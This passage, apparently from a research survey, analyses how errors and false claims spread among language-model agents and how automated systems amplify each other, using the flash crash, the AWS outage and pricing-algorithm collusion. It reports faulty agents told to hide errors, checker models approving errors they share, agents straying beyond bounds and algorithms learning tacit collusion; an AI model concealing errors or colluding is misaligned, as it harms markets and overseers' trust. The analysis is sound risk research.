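Other experiments found that a single false claim can spread to most or all of the agents in a group. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in groups of language-model agents and counted how many agents came to repeat it or rely on it. By the end, it had reached all the agents in groups with a central hub, 98% in a mesh, 92% in a layered chain, and 82% in a layered chain whose agents also talked to others in their own layer.

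Their model of the process has two parameters. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim persuades each recipient with probability β, and any agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. If m of an agent's contacts hold the claim, the agent adopts it in that round with probability

1 − (1 − β)<sup>m</sup>.

In the mesh, the best fit for β, the chance that an agent adopts the claim after hearing it from one other agent, was only 0.37, but an agent that heard it from three others at once would still have a 75% chance of adopting it. The best fit for δ, the chance that an agent drops the claim after adopting it, was at most 0.025 in every arrangement, so agents almost never dropped it.

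These results look much worse than the loss of 2 to 4 points that Yu and colleagues found, but Xie and colleagues counted the agents that used the claim, while Yu and colleagues scored the final answer. A claim can spread widely without changing the answer, and agents are more likely to reject one that contradicts facts in front of them.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, varied only the number of links between agents. Six agents running on the model grok-4.3 answered questions about fictional facts, and the researchers gave one of them a false answer to pass on. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted it directly when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. This was one third of the neighbours each time, so extra links increased the spread only by exposing more agents.

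That constant third follows from the experiment's design. The prompt rated the false report 80% reliable and each agent's private source between 74% and 90%. Two of the six private sources were below 80%, and the agents always followed the more reliable source. The experiment therefore confirms that links multiply exposure, but it does not measure how readily the model accepts false claims. It also shows how the branching model can fail in small groups. With five neighbours, R was 1.67, yet the cascade always stopped after one step because every agent had already heard the claim and made its decision.

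Links also help, because agents can compare answers. Niu and colleagues calculated that an agent that follows the majority needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time, if each answer is right 65% of the time and errors are independent. If each link adds 0.04 to R, 16 links give an R of 0.64, and the network stays below the threshold of 1 with fewer than 25 links per agent. If each link adds 0.08, 16 links give an R of 1.28, so no network is both accurate enough and below the threshold. In simulations with 32 agents and 0.04 added per link, the chance that an error reached at least seven agents rose from 4.6% with 16 links per agent to 19.6% with 30.

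The calculation changes in two cases. If neighbours share misconceptions, comparing answers helps less, but the risk of spread remains. If an agent divides a fixed amount of influence among its neighbours, R stays the same however many links there are. A designer who adds links therefore needs to know whether each recipient still gives a message the same weight.

### Error rates and faulty agents

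*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures how much one faulty agent lowers a group's performance. The groups had two to five agents and ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Average performance dropped by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat groups, and 5.5% in hierarchical groups, where one agent sees the work of several others. By task, the drop was largest in programming (22.6%) and smallest in translation (4.7%).

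The advantage of hierarchies may be smaller than it looks, because both hierarchical systems did all four kinds of task, while one of the two chain systems and one of the two flat systems did only programming, where errors were most harmful. Some of the faulty agents were also told to hide their errors, which makes those errors harder to catch than accidental ones.

Raising the share of messages that contained errors hurt performance more than putting more errors into each message, probably because a message with many errors is easier to recognise as bad. In a few cases, planted errors improved the result. One debate system running on GPT-3.5 did up to 12.1% better at judging texts, so some disagreement can be useful even when one side is wrong.

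### When later agents correct errors

Whether errors accumulate along a chain of agents depends on how often the agents correct what they receive. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of introducing an error and never corrects an earlier one. After ten agents, the result is wrong with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. If each agent also corrects half of the errors it receives, the probability levels off at 0.05/(1 − 0.95 × 0.5), or about 9.5%, however long the chain is.

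*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that later agents in a chain corrected some of the earlier agents' errors. In 250 chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. Across all the chains studied, agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the claims they inherited. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed or distorted some correct information.

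The order of the models makes these results hard to interpret. The averages in the paper imply that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The scores at the end of the chain may therefore be lower because of the model in that position, not because any errors were corrected. Running the same models in a different order would separate the two explanations.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared ways of organising agents in 260 configurations with equal computing budgets. By their measure of error amplification, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked and combined their work. The independent agents exchanged no messages, so no error could pass from one to another, although the researchers attribute the larger figure to errors that propagate unchecked. The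 comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of checking outputs before combining them than for the spread of errors between agents.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found that multi-agent systems did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse. The researchers attribute this decline to coordination, which left each agent less of the fixed budget for its own reasoning. Errors spreading between agents may also have contributed, but the totals do not show how much.

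### What makes a second check effective

Huang and colleagues tried telling agents to challenge the messages they received, and adding an inspector agent to review and correct messages. In the two most vulnerable systems, using both measures recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to the faulty agent. However, the planted errors affected only one agent, and the inspector did not share them.

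An agent that checks another agent's work will approve an error if it shares the misconception behind it. Kim, Garg and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that they overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. A second agent's approval is therefore weak evidence when both agents run on similar models, and a low number of reported errors may only mean that the checker makes the same mistakes.

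Outside evidence can break this dependence, and not every agent needs it. Yu and colleagues let agents look up documents relevant to the question, and compared giving the documents to every agent with giving them only to the agent their model identified as the weak point. Helping only that agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points compared with no lookup, and used 16% more text. It cost 55% to 60% as much as supplying every agent. It was also 4 points more accurate than supplying every agent for the largest model, but 2 points less accurate for the smallest and more than 2 points less accurate for the 14-billion-parameter model.

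## How automated systems amplify each other's actions

The cascades in the last section began with an agent that broke down or made an error. Harm can also build up among systems that all follow their rules correctly, if one system's action triggers a second system and the second system's response triggers the first again. Engineers call this a feedback loop. For example, a loudspeaker howls when a microphone picks up its sound, the amplifier makes the sound louder, and the microphone picks it up again.

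### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

In April 2011 two booksellers' pricing rules pushed the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 textbook, past $23 million on Amazon (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). When a member of Eisen's biology laboratory looked for the book, fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the sellers' rules from their prices.

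Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

On the second day, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57. Profnath's rule then set its own price at $3,530,663, and bordeebook's rule raised its price to $4,486,022. Eight such rounds, starting from $3,536,675.57, bring bordeebook's price to $23.7 million, the peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April. At this rate the price doubled about every three days.

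If one seller sets its price at *a* times its rival's and the rival responds with *b* times that, an initial price *p* becomes *p*(*ab*)<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* rounds. The price grows without limit when *ab* is greater than 1, stays the same when *ab* equals 1, and shrinks towards zero when *ab* is less than 1. Because profnath undercut by only 0.17%, almost any mark-up by bordeebook would have made prices climb. With a mark-up of 0.2%, they would have taken more than six years of daily rounds to double.

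Each rule works well against a price that doesn't change. If profnath had kept its price at $100, bordeebook's would have stayed at $127.06, so testing either program against a fixed competitor would have revealed no problem. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and charged enough extra to buy profnath's if an order came in.

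Either seller could have ended the climb alone by capping its program's price, so the two were not stuck in a bad equilibrium. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The episode did little damage because anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy.

In many loops, each reaction is smaller than the change that caused it. The gain of the loop, g, is the further change that a change of one unit causes. When g is less than 1, an initial change of one unit grows to a total of 1/(1 − g), as in the branching model of cascades. If each 1% fall in a share price causes sales that lower it by another 0.6%, an initial fall of 2% becomes 5%. With a gain of 0.9, it becomes 20%. When the gain is 1 or more, the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it.

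### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within little more than half an hour. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and securities, wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report's sequence of events and adds an analysis of who traded.

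Much of the selling took place in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

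High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, as did other investors. Arbitrage traders, who profit from price differences between markets, passed the selling pressure on to the stock market by buying futures and selling the corresponding shares or index funds. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

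The 9% rule could produce a feedback loop, because resales of the same contracts also count as volume. Suppose that other trading comes to B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells accounts for k trades, including the program's own sale. The program's sales then settle at 0.09B/(1 − 0.09k) a minute. That is about 10% of B if each contract changes hands once, and about 16% if it changes hands five times, even though no new investor wants to trade. With twelve trades per contract, each contract sold would lead the program to sell more than one more, and sales would speed up until the whole order was complete.

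Some resale did occur. Varma's *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* quotes the regulators' figures for the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27. High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts then, about 49% of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this "hot potato" trading. The figures do not show how many times each contract changed hands, so they are not enough to calculate the actual gain.

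Falling prices also triggered stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The futures exchange guarded against this by pausing trading when a chain of stop orders would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then set a new starting price by auction, as it did at the beginning of each trading day.

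The safeguard stopped trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, since it gave buyers a chance to place orders before the next sale. Varma puts the fund's whole sale at about 20 minutes, so the fund sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in the roughly seven minutes after the pause. Prices recovered anyway, so the size of the order alone cannot explain the fall.

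The pause did not cover individual shares, and many kept falling because sell orders, including stop-loss orders from private investors, found few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level, and most securities had recovered too.

### The dispute over causes

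Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the accounts on each side. They classed accounts as intermediaries if they bought and sold during the day without building up large positions, and divided these into high-frequency traders and slower market makers. The intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. The intermediaries could pass contracts on to later buyers, but they could not hold that many until those buyers arrived.

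High-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and this pattern was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Market makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash. The high-frequency programs could therefore take part in the crash without malfunctioning, and someone looking for unusual behaviour in them that afternoon would have missed their role.

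The official report drew part of its account from an early version of this study, so the study is not an independent check on the report. Several of the study's authors had also worked for the CFTC.

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on its market. In a letter to the SEC, it said that its markets had functioned properly and that about 1.6 million E-mini contracts had traded between 2 and 3 p.m. The fund's order was less than 5% of that volume. In a separate analysis, CME compared the range of futures prices in each minute with that of SPY, a fund that follows the same index. At the height of the crash, the futures range was as little as a fifth as wide as SPY's. CME took this as a sign that futures buyers were still plentiful, but it had an interest in that conclusion, and the regulators' count of waiting buy orders is evidence against it.

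Varma objects that the report never explains the hot-potato trading. He asks why high-frequency traders ended up with 200 more contracts if they were desperate to get rid of them. Euromoney's *Securities trading* also found market participants who doubted the regulators' account. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never sold at whatever price was on offer, but Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half of its sell orders did. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and accused him of contributing to the crash.

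CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". He pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers before the fund began to sell. The rival explanations differ mostly over what started the fall and how much each trader added to it. Stop-loss orders and arbitrage would pass on selling pressure whatever its source.

The 2010 crash shows that automated traders can amplify a fall in prices faster than people can respond, even when their programs run normally. No language-model agents took part, so the crash can't be used to estimate how strongly they would amplify a fall. They might sell more readily than the programs of 2010, or they might recognise an absurd price and buy.

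### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region disrupted thousands of sites and apps, including Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to two copies of a program that interfered with each other.

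Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates a service's name into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly drew up a list of working addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently entered the latest list in the directory, so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

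The failure required an unlucky order of events:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into long delays as it updated the directory.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor entered one of them.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new list with its old one. Its earlier check was by then out of date.
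4. The second Enactor began its routine deletion of old lists. It deleted the list that the first had just entered, which removed every address for DynamoDB.

Programmers call such a fault a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Each step was normal for the Enactor that took it. AWS had added copies of the Enactor to make the system more reliable, but the conflict could not have happened with only one. The deletion also left the directory in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

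DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time and recovered by 2:40 a.m. The wider disruption began with DynamoDB but lasted until 2:20 p.m., so about four fifths of it came after DynamoDB had recovered. The table shows the main stages.

| Start | What failed | Why | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | Connections to DynamoDB | Its directory entry was empty | Restored the addresses by hand |
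| 2:25 a.m. | Launches of new virtual machines | Retries overloaded the program that managed physical servers | Limited incoming work and restarted parts of the program |
| 6:21 a.m. | Network connections for new machines | Delayed configuration changes had piled up | Reduced the load |
| 5:30 a.m. | Some load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines | Health checks failed on machines that were not yet connected | Turned off automatic removal of capacity |

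The second stage was congestion during recovery. A management program had to renew a temporary registration, called a lease, for each physical server before it could start new virtual machines there. These renewals needed DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to renew them all. This took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and each one that timed out added another to the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse".

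AWS does not give the size of the queue, but an example shows why more time would not have cleared it. Suppose 12,000 servers need leases, the program handles 1,000 attempts a minute in order of arrival, and each attempt expires after five minutes. In the first five minutes, 5,000 servers get leases. The other 7,000 attempts expire, and their servers try again, adding 7,000 new attempts to the back of the queue. The program spends the next seven minutes on the expired attempts, and by then the new ones have expired too. This cycle repeats, so the program stays busy but no more servers get leases.

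At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited new work and began restarting parts of the program, which emptied its queues. In the example, every attempt would finish in time if the queue were empty and each batch had fewer than 5,000 attempts. By 5:28 all the servers had leases.

The load balancers then got into a feedback loop of their own. Health checks failed on new machines that had no network connection yet, so the system took the machines out of service and put them back when a check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health checks, and the delays made the system remove capacity from whole data-centre zones. Engineers broke the loop at 9:36 a.m. by disabling this automatic removal. AWS later planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove, and to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue.

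AWS had also designed its customer support site to ignore an account-information service if that service failed to respond. During the outage, the service responded with invalid data instead, which caused the site to lock out legitimate customers.

Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. Other customers had less warning that they depended on Virginia. In every AWS region, some users of the Redshift database service could not run queries because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia.

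The account comes from the company responsible, and The Pragmatic Engineer notes that it does not explain why the repair took so long. But the account gives precise times, and the company admits in it that engineers had no established procedure for handling the collapse.

The programs that failed were conventional automation, not language-model agents, but similar problems can affect such agents. Agents that rely on the same cloud service can all stop at once, whatever models they use. If they retry failed requests without waiting, they can also delay the recovery of the service they need, as the management program did. The outage doesn't show how persistently current agents retry, or what they do instead when a request fails.

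### Language models as traders

Researchers have begun to test how language-model traders respond to one another. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) used language models to repeat classic laboratory studies of herding, in which traders follow earlier trades and disregard their own information. The models relied mostly on their private information and made more rational decisions than people had. When the instructions steered them towards maximum profit, they also followed the crowd if that was the best choice.

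When agents in a market herd less, they amplify each other's trades less. But, as with shared faults, agents that read the same news and interpret it alike can trade in the same direction without following each other.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated stock market in which language models traded shares with one another. The agents kept to the strategies in their prompts, such as buying undervalued shares or following a trend, and the market sometimes produced bubbles. Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could lead many agents to act alike. Because the prompts largely determined the strategies, the simulation shows how such agents can affect prices, but not how a real population of them would.

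How much a market amplifies a fall in price depends on the mix of strategies among its agents. Suppose a 1% fall makes each of ten agents sell enough to lower the price by another 0.05%. Together they lower it by another 0.5%, a gain of 0.5, and repeated rounds of selling double the initial fall. With 19 such agents the gain is 0.95, and the total fall is 20 times the initial one, even though each agent reacts as before. If ten other agents bought as much on each fall as the first ten sold, their trades would cancel out and the initial fall would not be amplified.

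### What financial authorities name and measure

In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks across borders, named correlated trading as one way AI could make markets less stable. It also listed reliance on a few technology suppliers, cyber attacks, and weak models and data. In April 2025 the Bank of England added that trading programs might learn that they profit from market stress and act to cause it.

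By the second half of 2026 the emphasis had moved towards cyber attacks and operational failures. In the August *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned of a possible disorderly fall in markets and of risks from the most advanced AI. According to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026), Bailey put cyber risk first and asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once through shared technology. The AWS outage is a closer precedent for such disruption than the flash crash.

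The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, likewise found that advances in AI had increased cyber and operational risks. It also discusses AI as an investment, reporting high share prices for AI companies and a large rise in hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares. Borrowing creates a feedback loop because a fall in prices can force borrowers to sell, which lowers prices further. This could happen even if people made every trade, so the high share prices and increased borrowing are not evidence about AI traders.

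The FSB's October report on responsible use of AI, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that highly autonomous agents may act outside their intended boundaries and disrupt connected systems. The quoted warning doesn't estimate how likely this is. It also concerns agents that stray from their instructions, whereas the booksellers' programs and the high-frequency traders caused trouble while doing what their owners had designed them to do.

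Adoption is easier to measure. According to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 52% of financial firms that answered a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance were using agents, but 29% were only running pilots. The article lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as uses. A count of firms with agents is therefore weak evidence of how much agents trade, and no evidence of how strongly they react to each other.

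The FSB's June draft proposed that humans approve high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. This rule can catch one large mistaken payment, but it would do less against a loop of many small trades, each below the limit. In 2010, for example, high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds.

To measure the gain among AI traders, a regulator would need records that identify the account behind every trade, like those Kirilenko and colleagues used. It would also need to know which accounts run on language models, and which of those share a model or a supplier.

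## How competitors sustain high prices without an agreement

The two booksellers' programs pushed a textbook's price into the millions, but neither seller profited. Automated sellers can also keep prices profitably high without exchanging messages, as long as each expects its rivals to respond if it cuts its price.

### Why a price cut may not pay

Suppose two shops sell the same product at the same cost, and every customer buys from the cheaper one. If they trade for a single day, each gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge only what the product costs them and make no profit. A monopoly that owned both shops would make a profit of $100 a day, or $50 per shop.

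Now suppose the shops trade every day with no end date. Each charges the monopoly price until one of them undercuts it, after which both sell at cost forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A shop that undercuts by a cent earns almost $100 that day and nothing afterwards, while a shop that keeps its price high earns $50 every day.

The choice depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar of profit that arrives one period later. If n equal sellers share a monopoly profit of M per period, keeping the price high is worth (M/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals M/(n(1 − δ)). Undercutting is worth M. No seller gains by undercutting if

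M/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain a high price, the discount factor must be at least 0.5 with two sellers and 0.9 with ten. The threat to cut prices to cost is credible because a seller whose rivals all charge cost cannot earn more by charging a different price.

Frequent price changes make the condition easier to meet. At an interest rate of 10% a year, sellers that change prices once a year have a discount factor of about 0.91, which is enough to sustain high prices among up to 11 sellers. If they change prices daily and see each other's prices the same day, the limit rises to about 3,800 sellers.

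The condition doesn't determine which price the sellers will charge. At a lower price, the gain from undercutting and the profit at stake shrink in the same proportion, so any price between cost and the monopoly price can last. Charging cost every day is also an equilibrium. More generally, sufficiently patient players can sustain many different outcomes in a repeated game, a result known as the folk theorem. Sellers therefore have to settle on the same high price without discussing it. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) cites several economists who doubt that algorithms can realistically do this without illegal communication.

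### What makes high prices harder to sustain

With more sellers, each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain from undercutting the others. Undercutting doubles a seller's profit for one period if there are two sellers, and multiplies it by ten if there are ten.

Rivals take longer to punish a price cut when they cannot see it immediately. If they need k periods to notice, the seller that made the cut earns the whole market's profit, M, in each of them, and the condition for sustaining high prices becomes δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two sellers (n = 2) with a discount factor δ of 0.9 can sustain high prices with a delay of up to six periods. If sellers never see each other's prices, a seller that loses customers cannot tell whether a rival has undercut it or demand has fallen. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that a seller with poor data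 cannot credibly threaten to punish cuts, because it cannot reliably detect them.

When sellers' costs differ, a price war punishes the lower-cost seller less. Suppose customers will pay up to $10, and the product costs one shop $4 and the other $6. If the shops split the market at $10, the lower-cost shop earns an average of $3 per customer in the market. If it undercuts the other shop, it earns almost $6 per customer for one period. In the price war that follows, it can still charge just under $6 and earn almost $2 per customer. It therefore needs a discount factor of at least 0.75 to keep its price high, compared with 0.5 for two sellers with equal costs.

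Even one impatient seller can undermine high prices. A seller with market share s will keep its price high only if its discount factor is at least 1 − s. A seller with a discount factor of 0.4 therefore needs at least 60% of the market to keep its price high, and will undercut if it has only half.

### How a pricing algorithm learns

These calculations show that patient sellers can sustain high prices, but not that software would learn to do so. Most researchers who study this question use Q-learning. The Q-learning drivers in Braess's network kept one estimate for each route, but a pricing algorithm usually keeps one for each combination of a state s, such as both sellers' last prices, and a price a that it could charge next. Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging a now and, in every later period, the price with the highest estimate in that period's state.

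After the algorithm charges a, earns a profit π and observes the new state s′, it updates that one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′)].

Suppose the old estimate is 100, the profit is 6, the best estimate in the new state is 105, the learning rate α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The bracket equals 6 + 0.95 × 105 = 105.75, so the estimate rises to about 100.86.

Because the state includes the rival's last price, the algorithm can learn to respond to a price cut by the rival. The δ term lets it account for how the rival's later responses affect its own profit. It also has to try prices that look bad, so it picks prices at random, often at first and gradually less.

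A single Q-learner in a stable environment eventually finds the best strategy under mild conditions, but two learners have no such guarantee because each keeps changing the other's environment.

### The experiment of Calvano and colleagues

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which competing sellers used Q-learning to set prices. In the basic version, two firms sold similar but not identical products that cost 1 to supply. Each chose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price of about 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of about 1.92. Each algorithm based its choice on both firms' prices in the previous period, so it had 225 possible states and 3,375 estimates to learn, one for each price in each state.

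The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 pairs of algorithms for each. A session ended once neither algorithm had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods. They measured the result as a profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The gain is 0% under competition and 100% under monopoly. Average gains ranged from 70% to 90% across the combinations, and the combination the researchers studied most closely averaged 85%. If both firms charge the same price, an 85% gain corresponds to a price of about 1.77, or 20% above the competitive price.

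To find out why neither firm cuts its high price, the researchers took pairs that had finished learning, forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price in response, and both prices usually returned to their earlier level within about five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the firm that made it.

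The rival lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first firm's cut. When that cut was small, both firms then lowered their prices by more than the original cut. Calvano and colleagues regard this as evidence of punishment, because prices that were simply returning to their earlier level would not be expected to move further from it first.

The tests also included cases in which punishment could not sustain high prices. When the algorithms placed little value on the future (δ = 0.35), the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12% could have come from rounding to the available prices. Algorithms with no memory of past prices also earned little extra. The table shows how other changes to the market affected the gain.

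| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two equal sellers | 85% |
| One seller's cost halved | 76% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Four sellers | 56% |

The gain drops with more sellers partly because learning becomes harder. With four sellers, each must learn more than 750,000 estimates, but the researchers kept the amount of exploration the same. When they increased it for three sellers, the gain rose to almost 75%.

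### Sellers that take turns

In Calvano and colleagues' market, both firms set their prices at the same time. Klein argues that real sellers more often respond to a rival's posted price, so he had two Q-learners take turns setting prices. The learners sold identical products, chose from seven prices, and based each choice only on the rival's current price.

In 667 of 1,000 runs, the algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level, and neither could gain by changing its strategy alone. In 241 of these runs, they reached the monopoly price. When Klein forced one firm to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices spiralled down for a few periods and then jumped back, and that firm lost money overall.

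With 25 possible prices, the algorithms almost never reached an equilibrium. They usually undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply and the undercutting began again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. Within a run, the same seller always made the costly price increase, while its rival profited from it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but in these runs one seller could have earned more with a different strategy.

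### Slow learning and matching algorithms

Q-learning may be too slow to matter in practice. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to finish learning with average settings. That would take about 97 years if sellers changed prices every hour, or about 19 months if they changed them every minute.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning ends, and that firms can train algorithms in simulations first. To test how much such training helps, they paired trained algorithms with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. If prices changed hourly, even this relearning could take years.

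A firm could also program a punishment rule directly instead of having an algorithm learn one. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an algorithm that learned from simulated play to cooperate with a cooperative rival and to punish a price cut for one period. People could easily write such a rule by hand. The speed of Q-learning therefore limits how soon sellers might discover collusion by accident, but it doesn't limit how well a simple rule could sustain it.

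The simulations also rely on similar algorithms. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined Q-learning in detail. In the journal version, they point out that the competitors all commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, and give it the same settings and possible prices. They argue that so much coordination would itself suggest an explicit cartel agreement. They also found that the first alternative pricing rule they tried earned more than Q-learning, which gives a seller a reason to switch. They see no reason yet for competition authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel or program them to collude.

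There is also no evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning to set prices, according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024). Klein thinks real pricing software is unlikely to rely on Q-learning alone, and presents his simulation as a proof of concept. Neither simulation can therefore show how often collusion occurs in real markets.

### Punishment or failed learning

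The algorithms may also charge high prices because they have not learned that they would earn more by cutting prices. Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for ten customers, and each can charge $10 or $6. Each earns $50 if both charge $10 and $30 if both charge $6, but a seller that charges $6 while its rival charges $10 earns $60.

If the two algorithms happen to try the same price at the same time, each records earning $50 at the high price and $30 at the low one. Both then choose the high price, and neither records the $60 it could earn by undercutting the other. No threat keeps the price high, and a seller with a better algorithm would cut its price immediately.

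How long high prices would last depends partly on why sellers don't undercut each other. If punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, the sellers are in equilibrium, but if they have only failed to learn, any of them could still profit by cutting its price. Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments. The broader definition used so far counts high prices as tacit collusion even without such a scheme.

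Several studies support the explanation that high prices result from failed learning. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted output even more when they had no memory and did not value the future, conditions that rule out rational punishment. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes later had short-sighted algorithms also update their estimates for prices they had not charged, using what each price would have earned. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that this pushed prices down to the competitive level. Similarly, the Q-learning drivers in Braess's network lost their advantage when they began to learn about routes they had not taken. According to *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), Abada and Lambin's results on algorithms that store and trade energy suggest that imperfect exploration may explain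 some apparent collusion.

In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply to Asker and colleagues by distinguishing mechanical exploration from random exploration. An algorithm explores mechanically if it starts with unrealistically high estimates of what every price will earn, because each price it tries earns less than estimated and it moves on to the next. Calvano and colleagues accept that high prices learned this way can be spurious, but maintain that algorithms that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

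### An audit of the punishment

The main evidence for genuine collusion is the forced price cut, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market. On average, prices settled 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Because profits change little near the monopoly price, this corresponds to a profit gain of about 87%, close to the original result. After a forced cut, both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%.

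They then switched off learning and tested the strategies in other ways:

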